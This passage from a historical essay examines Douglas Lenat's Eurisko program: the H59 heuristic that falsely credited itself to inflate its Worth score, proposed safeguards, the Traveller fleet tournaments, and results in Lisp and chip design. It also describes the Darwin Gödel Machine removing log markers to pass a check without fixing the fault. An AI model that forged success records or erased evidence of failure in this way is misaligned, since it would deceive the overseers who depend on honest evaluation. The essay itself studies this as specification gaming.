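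H59 was also easier to catch because its score was so high. Lenat examined it because it seemed to be the best heuristic Eurisko had found. A similar rule that added its name to only a few conjectures might have scored 700, among heuristics that had earned their scores, and nobody would have had a particular reason to examine it.

### Protecting the evaluator

Lenat could have deleted H59, but he also wanted to prevent other rules from doing the same kind of thing, which was particularly difficult. The obvious safeguard, a heuristic that looks for rules that credit themselves, would have been vulnerable because Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code. A rule could have rewritten the check, lowered its Worth or deleted it. Lenat does not report that any rule did so. His point was that he couldn't use ordinary Eurisko parts to build a safeguard that was certain to stay in place.

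Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, although the project's original aim was to let the program edit all its own parts. He doesn't say what this code contained.

The contents of the protected code matter because, in Lenat's account, H59 changed the data used to calculate Worth, not the code that calculated it. A protected formula would still have given H59 a high score as long as H59 could write to the list of discoverers. To stop it, the protected code would also have had to control that list, for example by recording which heuristic was running when the program made a conjecture.

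Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT, thought the remedy was too limited. *Comparative Ecology* (1988) compared Eurisko to an ecosystem in which heuristics compete for processing time, and described H59 as a parasite because it consumed resources and returned nothing of value. Miller and Drexler argued that a frozen layer can prevent parasites only if it includes everything that assigns value. But then a large part of the program can never improve on its original design, although Lenat moved from AM to Eurisko so that this part could improve.

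Miller and Drexler also expected that banning direct self-reward would lead to indirect versions. Suppose heuristic J often gives heuristic K a high score. K does better if J has more influence, so any variant of K that happens to pass resources to J will tend to spread, even though neither heuristic credits itself. They call this a kickback to a judge. They offered their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test, and did not run a version of Eurisko in which this happened.

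They proposed replacing Worth with a currency that heuristics can't create. Each heuristic would pay for processor time and for other heuristics' help, and would charge any that used it. A group of useless heuristics that rewarded one another would run out of money, because they would keep paying for processor time and their payments to one another wouldn't increase the group's total. When a heuristic proved useful, the heuristics that created it would receive a royalty. People outside the system would supply the money in return for results.

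A fixed supply of credit would not have stopped H59 by itself. In the invented example, suppose the program divides 60 points equally among the heuristics named on each good conjecture and keeps the penalty for bad ones. P still comes first, with 610 points. B, the best of the other heuristics, ends with 550 instead of the 590 it would have had without P, because P's points now come out of the other heuristics' shares. In Miller and Drexler's market, the creators of a heuristic would agree in advance how to share its royalties, and the system would prevent any program from taking what another owned. The heuristics must not be able to change these ownership rules, so the proposal still has a protected layer, but that layer would contain no judgments about which heuristics are good.

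They also pointed out that Lenat changed his protected rules when he disliked their effects, and that he gave more computers to the versions of Eurisko he found promising. On this view, the most important safeguard was Lenat himself, because no heuristic could edit his judgement.

### The rule against machine-made heuristics

Lenat describes a second bug, which he found even stranger. In what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko eliminated this heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

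The rule was itself a machine-made heuristic, so it met its own condition. Any rule of this kind that works through all the heuristics will eventually reach itself. Lenat was lucky that it didn't come up last, because it would then have removed every other heuristic that Eurisko had written, including the ban on replacing AND with OR, if that ban already existed. It would also have removed H59, since the condition didn't distinguish useful rules from useless ones. Lenat doesn't say whether the program deleted any others first.

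H59 added a false entry to the record of each item's creator, and the other rule treated entries in that record as a measure of quality. Eurisko could instead have evaluated each heuristic by its results, as it did with the rules it put on probation after H12' failed.

### How the stories changed

Later accounts have altered both stories. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes the rule as searching for the new concepts with the highest Worth and putting its name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson had interviewed Lenat and may have learned this from him. But Lenat's paper, a first-hand account from the previous year, refers to conjectures and a list of discoverers. Johnson also left out the protected layer, so his article doesn't show how hard it was to prevent similar rules.

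Four years later, Miller and Drexler described the rule as listing itself as a creator of heuristics, and the Alignment Forum page on Eurisko does the same. In Lenat's version, the rule takes credit for conjectures, so it appears to be good at making discoveries in mathematics or some other field. If it took credit for heuristics instead, it would appear to be good at improving the program, which would make the story more relevant to recursive self-improvement. The Alignment Forum page adds that the false credit would cause the program to use the rule more often. That probably follows from the way Eurisko ordered its heuristics, but Lenat doesn't report it.

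Researchers also cite H59 as an early case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated measure of success but misses what its designer intended. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public list of such cases, which describes H59 as a game-playing agent that collects points. H59 was actually one heuristic within a program, and it accumulated Worth rather than points in a game. Lenat does not connect it with a game either. The heuristics he added by hand for Traveller were H61, H62 and H63, so if he numbered the heuristics in order, H59 came before the work on fleets.

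Richard Forsyth, in a passage that Kenyon reproduces on his website, wrote that Eurisko decided to delete its machine-made rules because it had noticed that human rules tended to be better. This explanation of the self-deleting rule is plausible, but Lenat mentions only an ill-advised experiment. Forsyth also wrote that the rule was the first one Eurisko erased, whereas Lenat wrote that it was "one of the first".

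### Can a rule without goals game anything?

Johnson wrote that H59 had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Lenat used the word "finessing" and called the episode a bug. A person who cheats knows what a test is for and tries to get a good mark without serving that purpose. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 contained any description of its own Worth, or of what Worth was for. Its rule was to add a name to a list when a new conjecture had a high score.

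"Specification gaming" refers to a gap between a measure and what its designer intended, so only the designer needs to have an intention. H59 is a clear case by this definition, because Lenat intended the measure, Worth, to show which heuristics helped to make discoveries. The fleets that exploited loopholes in the Traveller rules are a less clear case, because Lenat wanted to win under those rules, and his fleets did.

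Eurisko's scoring could have worked like natural selection. Miller and Drexler point out that genes have no minds or motives, yet selection favours those that behave as if they wanted to reproduce. Eurisko produced many variants of its heuristics, mostly by edits made without regard to their effect on the scores, and then gave more time to those that scored well. A variant that inflated its own score would do well, whatever the reason for the edit that produced it. But Lenat describes a single rule, H59, that rose quickly, not a series of rules that got better at inflating their scores. H59 may simply have been a lucky edit that the scoring then rewarded.

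A more recent case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program built around a large language model, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It makes purposeful changes to its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them to build on. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the program to make fewer false claims about having used tools, such as saying it had tested its code when it had not. Their scoring method relied on markers in the program's logs to detect these claims. One version got a top score by removing the markers, without fixing the fault.

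In both cases, the scoring relied on records that the system being evaluated could change, and people found the problem by looking at what the code did instead of at the score. H59 added false evidence of success, whereas the 2025 program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, removed evidence of failure. The larger difference is that a language model wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit in response to a request to fix the fault, so the text describing the problem could influence the edit. Eurisko had no such description of what Lenat wanted, only the scores and the heuristics that set them.

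## The Traveller fleet-design tournaments of 1981 and 1982

A war game against strangers gave Eurisko a test whose result its heuristics couldn't change, as they could the records behind their own Worth. The game was Traveller, a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop of Normal, Illinois. In its Trillion Credit Squadron competition, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships, then fought other players' fleets using dice and tables. Lenat entered the tournament at Origins, an American war-game convention, on the July 4 weekend of 1981. It had six single-elimination rounds.

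The rules filled three booklets, with more than 100 pages on costs, limits and trade-offs. A designer chose each ship's size, armour, engines, fuel, computer and weapons. Armour protected a ship but made it less agile, and so easier to hit. In the Traveller forum thread *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, players replying to collins355 list that year's conditions for the whole fleet. It could use no technology above level 12 and no more than 200 pilots, and it had to be able to travel a set distance between stars. Ships holding at least 10 per cent of its fuel also had to be able to refuel from the atmosphere of a gas giant.

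Lenat chose the game partly for its thick rulebooks and partly because fleet design, more than tactics, decided most battles. A program that designed good fleets could therefore win without knowing how to play well.

Lenat thought the win more significant because nobody on the project had played the game before the tournament or seen it played. But the competition was new to his opponents too. A contributor to the forum thread *What is a Safari Ship?* found an advertisement in which the publisher promised to release the Trillion Credit Squadron booklet at that summer's conventions, so the entrants must have worked from early copies. His opponents already knew the older ship-design rules. petedavies, a player who has researched the event, thinks the tournament probably used the 1980 edition of those rules.

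### The number of possible fleets

Lenat estimated that a ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 possible values each, which gives 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with a different design. Choosing 100 designs independently gives 10<sup>5000</sup> ordered lists. The order of the ships doesn't matter, so dividing by the roughly 10<sup>158</sup> ways to arrange them leaves about 10<sup>4842</sup> possible fleets.

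Most of these fleets would break a rule or exceed the budget, and nobody would want 100 different designs. But there are still 10<sup>300</sup> combinations of six designs, the number in the winning fleet, before the player decides how many of each to build.

Eurisko took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate a battle. Lenat put the total processor time at 1300 hours, and Johnson put the number of battles at some 10,000. Together these figures give an average of about 8 minutes a battle, which is within that range.

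The 1300 hours probably cover both tournaments. Lenat gave the figure in a paper that he revised in October 1982, as the time Eurisko had spent "by now". In the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, a contributor quotes the abstract of an article that dates the first year's work to June 1981. Lenat typed in the energy gun on 4 June, about 720 hours before the tournament, so a single machine could not have run for 1300 hours in that time, though he sometimes used more than one.

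### Turning the rules into concepts

Lenat added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand, each about half a page long. Most were things like weapons, screens and types of damage, and two represented new kinds of activity, playing a game and running a simulation.

Lenat also wrote three heuristics, H61, H62 and H63, for managing a simulated battle. They checked whether it was over, tried to predict the winner, and looked for battles that would never end. One method was to track the relative strength of the two sides. If the ratio always favoured one side and kept growing, that side would win. If it barely changed for several rounds, the battle was a draw. He later added tic-tac-toe and Go to make sure that the general concepts about games weren't specific to Traveller.

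Eurisko began designing fleets through a general heuristic, not a special command. One of the new concepts, PlayTravellerFleetBattle, had an empty Examples slot, so the heuristic put "find examples of PlayTravellerFleetBattle" on the agenda for games. AM had started on sets in the same way, but for Eurisko, finding an example meant designing fleets and fighting a simulated battle.

Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Each was fairly fast, had moderate armour and some small weapons, and carried one huge gun, called a spinal mount, that could destroy another ship with a single shot. Most human players brought something similar. Eurisko then mutated the fleet by changing features such as the number, size and weapons of its ships. It used the game's rules to avoid illegal designs, or to discard them before a battle.

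### What Eurisko learned from its battles

After each battle, Eurisko looked for differences between the winning and losing fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It then tried to find out which rule was right.

Suppose 50 heavily armoured ships beat 20 lightly armoured ones. Either "build more ships" or "use more armour" would explain the result. Eurisko would first test both rules on the battles it had already recorded. If both fit those results, it would design new fleets that each followed only one rule, and have them fight, such as 50 lightly armoured ships against 20 heavily armoured ones.

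Sometimes fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design. Lenat compared these cases to local maxima, designs that no small change can improve even though a better one exists.

The mutations were random at first. Then Eurisko began to find that fleets with more ships, smaller ships and more armour usually won, and it used these lessons to limit later mutations. Over many battles, its ships became slower and more heavily armoured, which is why the energy gun lost Worth. Large numbers of small missile weapons gradually replaced the big spinal guns.

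Eurisko also found a more general rule, that the best choice in almost all decisions about a Traveller fleet is nearly, but not quite, extreme. Its final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed. The main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and one weapon of each small type instead of none or many.

The rule greatly narrows the search, even though it doesn't specify which extreme to approach. If only the second-lowest and second-highest of a parameter's 10 values are worth trying, a ship with 50 parameters has 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, designs to consider instead of 10<sup>50</sup>. Lenat doesn't explain why near-extreme values did so well, though a quirk in the damage rules accounts for the single small weapons.

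Eurisko made some discoveries by accident. In one simulated battle, a hopeless fleet included a tiny, very agile boat with no armour. The rest of the fleet was lost, but the weapons on the enemy's larger ships could not hit the boat, so the enemy could never finish the battle. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one such ship in every fleet. Another rule then led it to look for a ship that could destroy the boat, in case an opponent used the same tactic.

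The search eventually produced a ship that would have been nearly useless in an ordinary fight. According to Lenat, it had no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam glanced off armour, but it was very easy to aim, so it could hit a small boat that dodged everything else.

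### The fleet of 1981

Wiseman reported on the tournament that year in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, the game's magazine, and Lenat cites the article for the fleet's full specifications. The specifications appeared in the magazine's tenth issue, and players have since copied them onto several websites. In the version that collins355 posted, the 96 ships belong to six classes. The table's last column relies partly on comments in the thread containing that version.

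| Class | Ships | Tons each | Agility | List price each (billion credits) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | 13.0 | Main line of armoured missile ships |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | 17.6 | Tanker, with missiles against small ships |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | 22.3 | Carries a large meson gun to kill big ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | 27.8 | Kills small, agile ships |
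| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.9 | Very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | 0.1 | Small fighter, purpose unclear |

Most of the ships had cheap hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids. Only the Garters and Quellers were streamlined, so only they could refuel from a gas giant. Between them they held about 13 per cent of the fuel inside the fleet's hulls, a little over the required 10 per cent.

The list prices total about 1.23 trillion credits, well over the budget. But a 20 per cent discount on every ship after the first of its class would reduce this to 998 billion, so the listed prices probably don't include such a discount.

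The listing doesn't quite match Lenat's account. He described one small defensive ship without armour, but the listing has seven Wasps, which carry missiles and have the same armour code as the main ships. The Quellers have some armour too. Eurisko may have improved both designs later, or Lenat may have simplified his description.

The main ships also carried drop tanks of fuel outside their hulls. Each ship could hold 555 tons of fuel inside and 5,550 tons in its drop tanks, so it could meet the travel requirement while using very little of its protected space for fuel. A contributor to *What is a Safari Ship?* argues that such a fleet would be hopeless in a real campaign, because it couldn't travel to a second battle after its first. The tournament didn't test this, since each winner's fleet was fully repaired, including its drop tanks, before the next round.

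### Two loopholes

Lenat's clearest example of how Eurisko exploited the rules involves crew size. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the number of people aboard fell to the largest power of 10 below the current number, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first crew hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship, whereas a crew of 99 would have fallen to 10. A second hit would reduce the 100 to 10.

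In the published listing, each main ship has a crew of 131 and 35 marines. If the 131 includes the marines, 96 others ran the ship, and the first crew hit would have left 100 people. This looks like the same trick with different numbers, but the listing doesn't include the minimum crew.

The other loophole is why most of the ships had a single laser that Lenat said was no use in combat. Weapons were grouped into batteries, and a hit normally destroyed one battery. But if a ship had only one battery of a given type, each hit lowered that battery's strength by only one step. The main ships had one laser battery of strength 3 and one energy-weapon battery of strength 4, which together could absorb seven hits, whereas two ordinary batteries would absorb two.

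By early 1982, other players were also using this trick. Housman, who ran Traveller tournaments, complained in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) that designers bought single batteries "not to fight with" but to benefit from the rule. Lenat's files at Stanford included a copy of Housman's draft.

### How the battles went

Almost every other entrant had about twenty large ships, each with a spinal mount, light armour and fairly high agility. Lenat describes the usual battle against such a fleet but gives no figures after the third exchange of fire.

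| Exchanges of fire | Ships left in Lenat's fleet | Ships left in the opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | not given | 0 |

In the first exchange, the opponent sank 15 of Lenat's ships and lost 5 of its own. But those 5 were a quarter of its fleet, while the 15 were less than a sixth of Lenat's. The opponent's firepower therefore shrank faster, and it sank only 11 ships in the second exchange. After four exchanges, Lenat had lost about half his fleet, and the opponent had lost 95 per cent.

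These numbers are probably rounded, since they are based on all 96 ships fighting. Only the 75 missile ships formed the main line, and the Wasps and Bees began the battle inside larger ships.

Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents resigned in the first or second exchange. Most battles in the tournament took two to four hours, but most of Lenat's took a few minutes.

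The final was different because the opponent also had slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons. But he had no very fast ships, and nothing that could hit one. Lenat pointed out that if he started to lose, he could withdraw all his ships except the fast one. The rules let damaged ships repair themselves, and they could do so while the opponent fired at a ship he couldn't hit. Lenat could then bring the repaired fleet back, and repeat this as many times as he needed to. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

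The win put Lenat's entry first in the national rankings and earned it the title of honorary admiral in the game's imaginary navy. But Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a war-gaming blog, lists two other national tournaments that year, in New Jersey and Wisconsin. Martin Misciagna won one and Mike Moline the other, and there was no play-off. The blogger thinks Lenat would have beaten both because their fleets were conventional. Housman, writing a few months after the events, gave a different impression, saying that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won the 1981 tournaments, not the wedge-shaped warships people had expected.

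### New rules and a second win

According to Lenat, the tournament's directors were chagrined that such a bizarre fleet had won and changed the rules to remove the features it had relied on. For instance, they banned repairs, so an unhittable ship was no longer much use.

Housman's draft, in a file dated 4 February 1982, gives a fuller idea of what worried them. Some games had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. His proposals included:

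- ending repairs in tournaments;
- giving every shot at a small fighter some chance of hitting;
- limiting ammunition, because a missile launcher could fire for ever;
- destroying a small battery with one hit, even if it was the only one of its type.

The draft didn't settle the rules for that year. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final version only about a week before the tournament, and that in 1981 this wouldn't have given Eurisko enough time to find a winning design. By 1982 it had general heuristics that still applied. Many of its specific heuristics were useless, but the one about near-extremes soon led it to a ship with almost no defences, which became important in the new fleet.

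Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, unlike the slow, armoured ships of 1981. They still had no large weapons, although the new rules had made these much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at both fleets. In the 1982 final, the opponent resigned without firing a shot, and Lenat attributed this to the ships that had almost no defences.

This second win is the best evidence from Traveller that Eurisko's heuristics, and not only its finished designs, were useful. The program reached a design at the opposite end of the range by applying a lesson from the previous year. But we have only Lenat's word for how it did so. He may also have known many of the likely changes, since Housman's draft listed them five months in advance. Nobody seems to have published the 1982 fleet. Both petedavies and Hobby Pages have looked for it without success.

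### Did the ships destroy themselves?

Traveller players also tell a story that Eurisko destroyed its own slow or damaged ships, because one slow ship could lower the agility rating of a whole fleet.

Lenat didn't mention this loophole in the paper he revised three months after the second tournament. The omission is odd because he had described the crew loophole in detail and this one is even more striking, though he may have left it out because he covered the 1982 fleet in a single paragraph.

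Housman's draft makes the story more plausible. He proposed that players could abandon damaged ships during a battle. In a comment in the draft, someone who signed only as BE added that a fleet's agility should depend on the ships still in the fighting or reserve lines. Under that rule, abandoning a slow ship would raise the fleet's agility rating. Agility also mattered more under the draft, since ships with an agility advantage of 2 over the enemy fleet could attack its reserve line. But an abandoned ship would count as a total loss if the judges had to compare damage at the end.

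We don't know whether the organisers adopted these proposals. If they did, Lenat's fleet could have gained by abandoning its slow ships. Later storytellers may have turned this into the claim that the fleet sank its own ships, which I would not treat as established.

### Why Lenat did not enter in 1983

In his 1983 paper, Lenat still planned to compete again. He expected the next rules to ban drop tanks and force a complete redesign, and wrote that he looked forward to the challenge. A ban followed at some point. Tom R, on a Traveller mailing list, quotes an official rules correction that excludes fleets that need drop tanks to meet the travel requirement.

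In 1984, Lenat told Johnson why he had changed his plan. He said the organisers were very unhappy about the second win, "basically asked us not to compete again", and would end the tournaments if he entered in 1983 and won. He didn't want that, so he stayed away.

Some later accounts say that the organisers banned Lenat. Lenat said they made a request backed by a threat, and he chose to comply. His is the only account we have from anyone involved, so we don't know how seriously the organisers meant the threat.

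### Who designed the fleets?

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, but added that neither could have won alone. He reviewed the heuristics each morning, after about 12 hours of machine time, so 1300 hours would mean more than 100 reviews.

Lenat credits Eurisko with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognising the significance of most of them. He says he recognised the significance of the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of the program's time. But he also removed some heuristics and rewarded others, which influenced what Eurisko tried next, so we can't neatly separate its ideas from his choices. He typed in the rules and the starting fleet, and made the argument about endless repairs that ended the 1981 final. The 60/40 split is his impression, not a measurement.

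In the LessWrong discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, contributors were more sceptical. One argued that Lenat was promoting his software and had probably given it too much credit, and that Eurisko may have been little more than a tool for tedious calculations. Another pointed out that automating the dice and tables alone would let a player try far more battles than anyone could by hand. A third thought that most entrants were role-playing as admirals while Lenat was trying to win.

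There is some evidence that people could find such fleets without Eurisko. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar fleet, though a less extreme one. According to Hobby Pages, it had many small, heavily armoured ships but none of Lenat's specialists. Other players also looked for loopholes. Housman mentions attempts to get around the limit on pilots by using robots, as well as the single batteries. (Some of them may have copied Lenat, whose fleet was in print by then.)

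The specialist ships are a better sign of what Eurisko contributed. No other entrant in 1981 had an unhittable ship like Lenat's, and the threat of using it decided the final. Nobody knows whether his fleet would have beaten the runner-up's without it, because the two fleets never fought.

Lenat also reports that the game's designers had analysed it by computer using linear programming, which finds the best mix of purchases within fixed limits, assuming that costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amounts. Their answer was a fleet of about twenty huge ships, close to the one Lenat gave Eurisko to start with, so using a computer was not enough by itself to find a much different design.

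Lenat doesn't describe the designers' model, but a model of that kind would miss what Eurisko found because many of the loopholes depended on sudden jumps. Going from 99 to 101 people has no effect on a ship until a shot hits the crew, when the difference becomes decisive. A program that simulates whole battles can find such jumps by chance, even if nobody has told it where to look.

But that is an argument for simulation, not necessarily for Eurisko's heuristics. Lenat wrote that no systematic or random analysis was likely to succeed in so large a space, but a simple program wouldn't need to cover the space. It could start from the same twenty ships, try raising and lowering each of one ship's 50 parameters, keep the best change and repeat. Each step would take 100 battles, so 10,000 battles would allow 100 steps. The program might get stuck at a local maximum, where Eurisko's rules for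 trying something very different could have helped. Lenat didn't report running a simpler program for comparison.

The LessWrong post proposed a similar test using publicly known methods such as genetic programming, in which a computer breeds and selects designs. It suggested that Lenat's win probably had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, and that any program that simulated enough battles would do well. If ordinary methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko had something special. Another contributor found the listing of the 1981 fleet, so a new program's designs could fight the original, but nobody in the discussion reported running such a test. Even a successful attempt would not explain the 1982 win, which depended on how quickly a program could adapt to new rules, and the 1982 fleet is missing, so new designs can't be compared with it.

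## Results in mathematics, Lisp programming, chip design and other domains

Eurisko's Traveller designs had to beat those of strangers, but the judges of its work in seven other fields were mostly Lenat and the people working with him. Two of those fields were heuristics and kinds of slot, which Eurisko revised mainly while working on something else. The table gives the set-up, figures and opinions that Lenat reported for the other five.

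| Field | Set-up | Figures | Lenat's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AM's starting concepts, with 50 heuristics in place of AM's 243 | About 500 hours; 1,000 new concepts considered, 200 of them interesting, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot | No powerful new heuristic specific to mathematics |
| Lisp programming | Units for 200 common Lisp functions and about half of Eurisko's own | None for successes or failures | "Entertaining"; edits worked only on code stored in units |
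| Chip design | A language for describing three-dimensional devices, and a simulator | Roughly 10,000 hours; about one interesting device in 500 candidates | "Quite successful" |
| Simulated evolution | Simulated animals that compete and have mutated offspring | None | Rapid progress with heuristics, almost none without |
| Go | General strategies taken from chess and bridge | None | Never played very well, but the strategies carried over |

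### Mathematics

The fifty heuristics covered most of what AM's 243 had done, and Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. Lenat estimated that the program spent about half its time on useful results and a quarter on awful concepts, which he thought slightly better than AM's record.

Only 200 of the thousand concepts Eurisko considered were interesting, while Lenat had rated about two-thirds of AM's new concepts at least acceptable. These figures may not be comparable, because Eurisko's thousand may include ideas that it dropped at once. Johnson also reports that AM's hit rate fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent, a decline that the average does not show. However, AM needed only about an hour of processor time for its results, while Eurisko had 500 hours.

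Lenat's programs also found the primes in a second way. Every whole number above 1 is the sum of two smaller ones, so a program that has found an analogy between addition and multiplication might conjecture that every such number is also the product of two smaller ones. This is true of 12 (3 × 4) but not of 13. One heuristic was to define the class for which a failed analogy does hold, which gave the composite numbers. Another was to name the exceptions if they were much rarer, which gave the primes.

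Other attempts produced little. The only numbers equal to their own number of divisors are 1 and 2. The program loosened this to numbers no larger than their number of divisors, but again found only 1 and 2. There are no others because if n is greater than 2, then n − 1 doesn't divide it, so n has fewer than n divisors. The program had no way to prove this, so it searched for a long time before discarding the new concept and keeping a small conjecture.

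Lenat called the eleven new heuristics valuable, but wrote that none of the powerful ones he had hoped for in set theory or number theory had appeared. The rule about finding a fast way to compute an inverse, for example, isn't specific to either field. He suggested that great mathematicians had already explored these fields thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a way.

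He didn't run a test to distinguish between these explanations. He mentions that a first session on graph theory, a younger subject, turned up the class now known as uniquely geodesic graphs, in which any two connected points have exactly one shortest path. That fits the first explanation, but he doesn't say how much of the work the program did.

### Lisp programming

Lenat wanted a unit for every function in Eurisko and for every Lisp function these called. He got far enough for the program to collect data on Lisp as it had on numbers. Two of the functions it studied were tests for sameness. EQUAL returns true if two structures have the same contents, whereas EQ returns true only if they are the same object in the computer's memory:

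```
(SETQ X (LIST 'A 'B))
(SETQ Y (LIST 'A 'B))

(EQUAL X Y)   returns T
(EQ X Y)      returns NIL
(EQ X X)      returns T
```

Eurisko started with no recorded link between the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL. From examples, it correctly conjectured that EQ is a more specialised version of EQUAL. A heuristic then proposed running EQ at the start of EQUAL to see if this saved time, and to Lenat's surprise, it did. A small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp on the Xerox machines, made EQUAL much slower than EQ when both inputs were the same object. Other people were using the software, and its maintainers fixed the bug immediately. The discovery is therefore one of Eurisko's few results that did not depend on Lenat's opinion of what was interesting.

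The program had a general heuristic to replace a function g with a function f wherever possible if f could often substitute for g and used fewer resources. From this it derived the rule that EQ should replace EQUAL to save time, and it went through its own code making the change. Some replacements helped, but most introduced bugs, because EQ gives the wrong answer when the code must test whether two lists have the same contents, while the reverse change, from EQ to EQUAL, was safer but rarely useful.

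Eurisko then defined the structures that can be EQUAL without being EQ, and grouped everything else into a new class. Lisp programmers call these atoms, the symbols and other items that can't be split into a first item and a rest. The program began to overwrite the "rest" of atoms, where Lisp may keep internal data. Lenat compared this to human history, writing that "once Eurisko discovered atoms it was able to destroy its environment". He added that the damage was hard to prevent.

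Eurisko made a similar discovery about joining lists. APPEND copies the first list before attaching the second, whereas NCONC is faster because it alters the first list. Any other part of the program that still uses that list then gets the extra items too. Eurisko grouped such functions into a class of fast but dangerous ones, a concept Lenat thought useful for Lisp programmers.

Eurisko also learned from the errors it caused by deleting conditions. Its new heuristic was that AND sometimes means "do these in order" and sometimes "these can be checked together", and that deleting a condition is likely to work only in the second case. This is sound advice that experienced programmers already knew.

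Lenat thought the many failures occurred because a large program is a carefully engineered object, with thousands of parts in a kind of unstable equilibrium. He wrote in the companion paper that most small changes to a program have either no effect or a catastrophic one. For example, an extra input that the code never uses changes nothing, while a missing check can stop the program. AM's short definitions had mostly avoided this problem.

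### Three-dimensional chips

In July 1981, the month of the first Traveller win, Lenat began working on chips with William Sutherland, who knew both AI and electronics, and James Gibbons, a Stanford professor. Gibbons had built some of the first chips with more than one layer of transistors. He deposited a thin film of silicon on a finished layer and melted it with a laser, so that it recrystallised into material good enough for more transistors. Lenat and colleagues thought that few such chips existed mainly because nobody had designs worth building. They spent six months part-time on three experiments.

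In its first work on chip design, Eurisko combined regions of semiconductor and simulated the movement of electric charge through them. It soon produced well-known devices such as the diode and two kinds of transistor. The researchers were not impressed, because they had chosen the language for describing devices with these in mind, and each was a short expression in it. Gibbons decided that this level of detail was too low. He offered to work out how to make any interesting design that Eurisko found at a higher level.

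The new level treated a device as a stack of equal cubes, or tiles, in layers. The tiles were metal, insulator, undoped silicon (the "channel"), or silicon with one of two kinds of added impurity, n or p. The simulator had two main rules:

- a channel tile connects the n tiles on either side of it if the metal above or below is at a high voltage;
- a channel tile connects the p tiles on either side of it if the metal above or below is at a low voltage.

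In the second experiment, Eurisko combined tiles at random for thousands of hours. Its best-known result was a tiny flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The researchers couldn't see why it worked until they modelled it with coloured bathroom tiles. While editing its own code, Eurisko had removed the conditions that kept the simulator inside the edges of the device. The simulator therefore treated the right edge as if it were joined to the left edge turned upside down. A real device would work this way if someone joined its ends with a half-twist to make a Möbius strip. The device would use far fewer regions than an ordinary memory cell, but Lenat and colleagues conceded that it wasn't economical to manufacture.

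The third experiment kept the tiles and added about a hundred heuristics, many from Eurisko's other fields. One was to make a structure more symmetrical. Applied to an ordinary transistor, which has metal above the channel, it added metal below. The two n tiles were now connected if either piece of metal was high, which is the logical operation OR. With p tiles, the two were connected unless both pieces of metal were high, which is NAND.

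The heuristic's twelfth suggestion combined the two. It had one channel tile in the middle, a pair of n tiles on opposite sides, a pair of p tiles on the other two sides, and metal above and below. Suppose one n tile and one p tile are permanently high. The tiles opposite them then give the outputs:

| Metal above | Metal below | n output (OR) | p output (NAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | High |
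| Low | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | High |
| High | High | High | Low |

In the middle two rows, a current of electrons and a current of positive charges cross inside the same thin piece of silicon. When copies of the device fill a block, each outer tile is shared by two neighbouring devices, so a device that needs seven tiles on its own needs only four. The researchers said that nobody would have guessed this was possible before they saw the design. Gibbons made working examples in April 1982.

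### How good were the chip results?

In the two tile experiments, Eurisko searched the same kind of space with and without heuristics, a comparison missing from the Traveller work. Each design took 0.9 seconds without heuristics and about 30 seconds with them. According to Lenat and colleagues, the share of valuable devices rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10. On these figures, finding a valuable device took about two and a half hours without heuristics and five minutes with them.

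The authors' other figures conflict with these. In the same paper, they write that the unguided runs convinced them the hit rate was below one in a billion. That rate can't have been measured, because a billion designs at 0.9 seconds each would take 250,000 hours. The rate of one in 10 seems to rest on the first dozen suggestions, six of which were very good, and all of these came from one heuristic that started with a transistor everyone knew was useful. Lenat's later figure was one interesting device in 500 plausible candidates. At 30 seconds each, 500 candidates would take about four hours, longer than the unguided search needed at one in 10,000. The speed or the standard for "interesting" may have changed between the two papers, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

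The devices also varied in novelty. Gibbons had already invented one of the first dozen, a transistor pair controlled by a single piece of metal, and had used it in his first multi-layer chip. This shows that the heuristic could find designs an expert valued, but also how much the claim of novelty depended on Gibbons, since few other people would have recognised the device. The researchers invented several more while working out how to describe chips to Eurisko.

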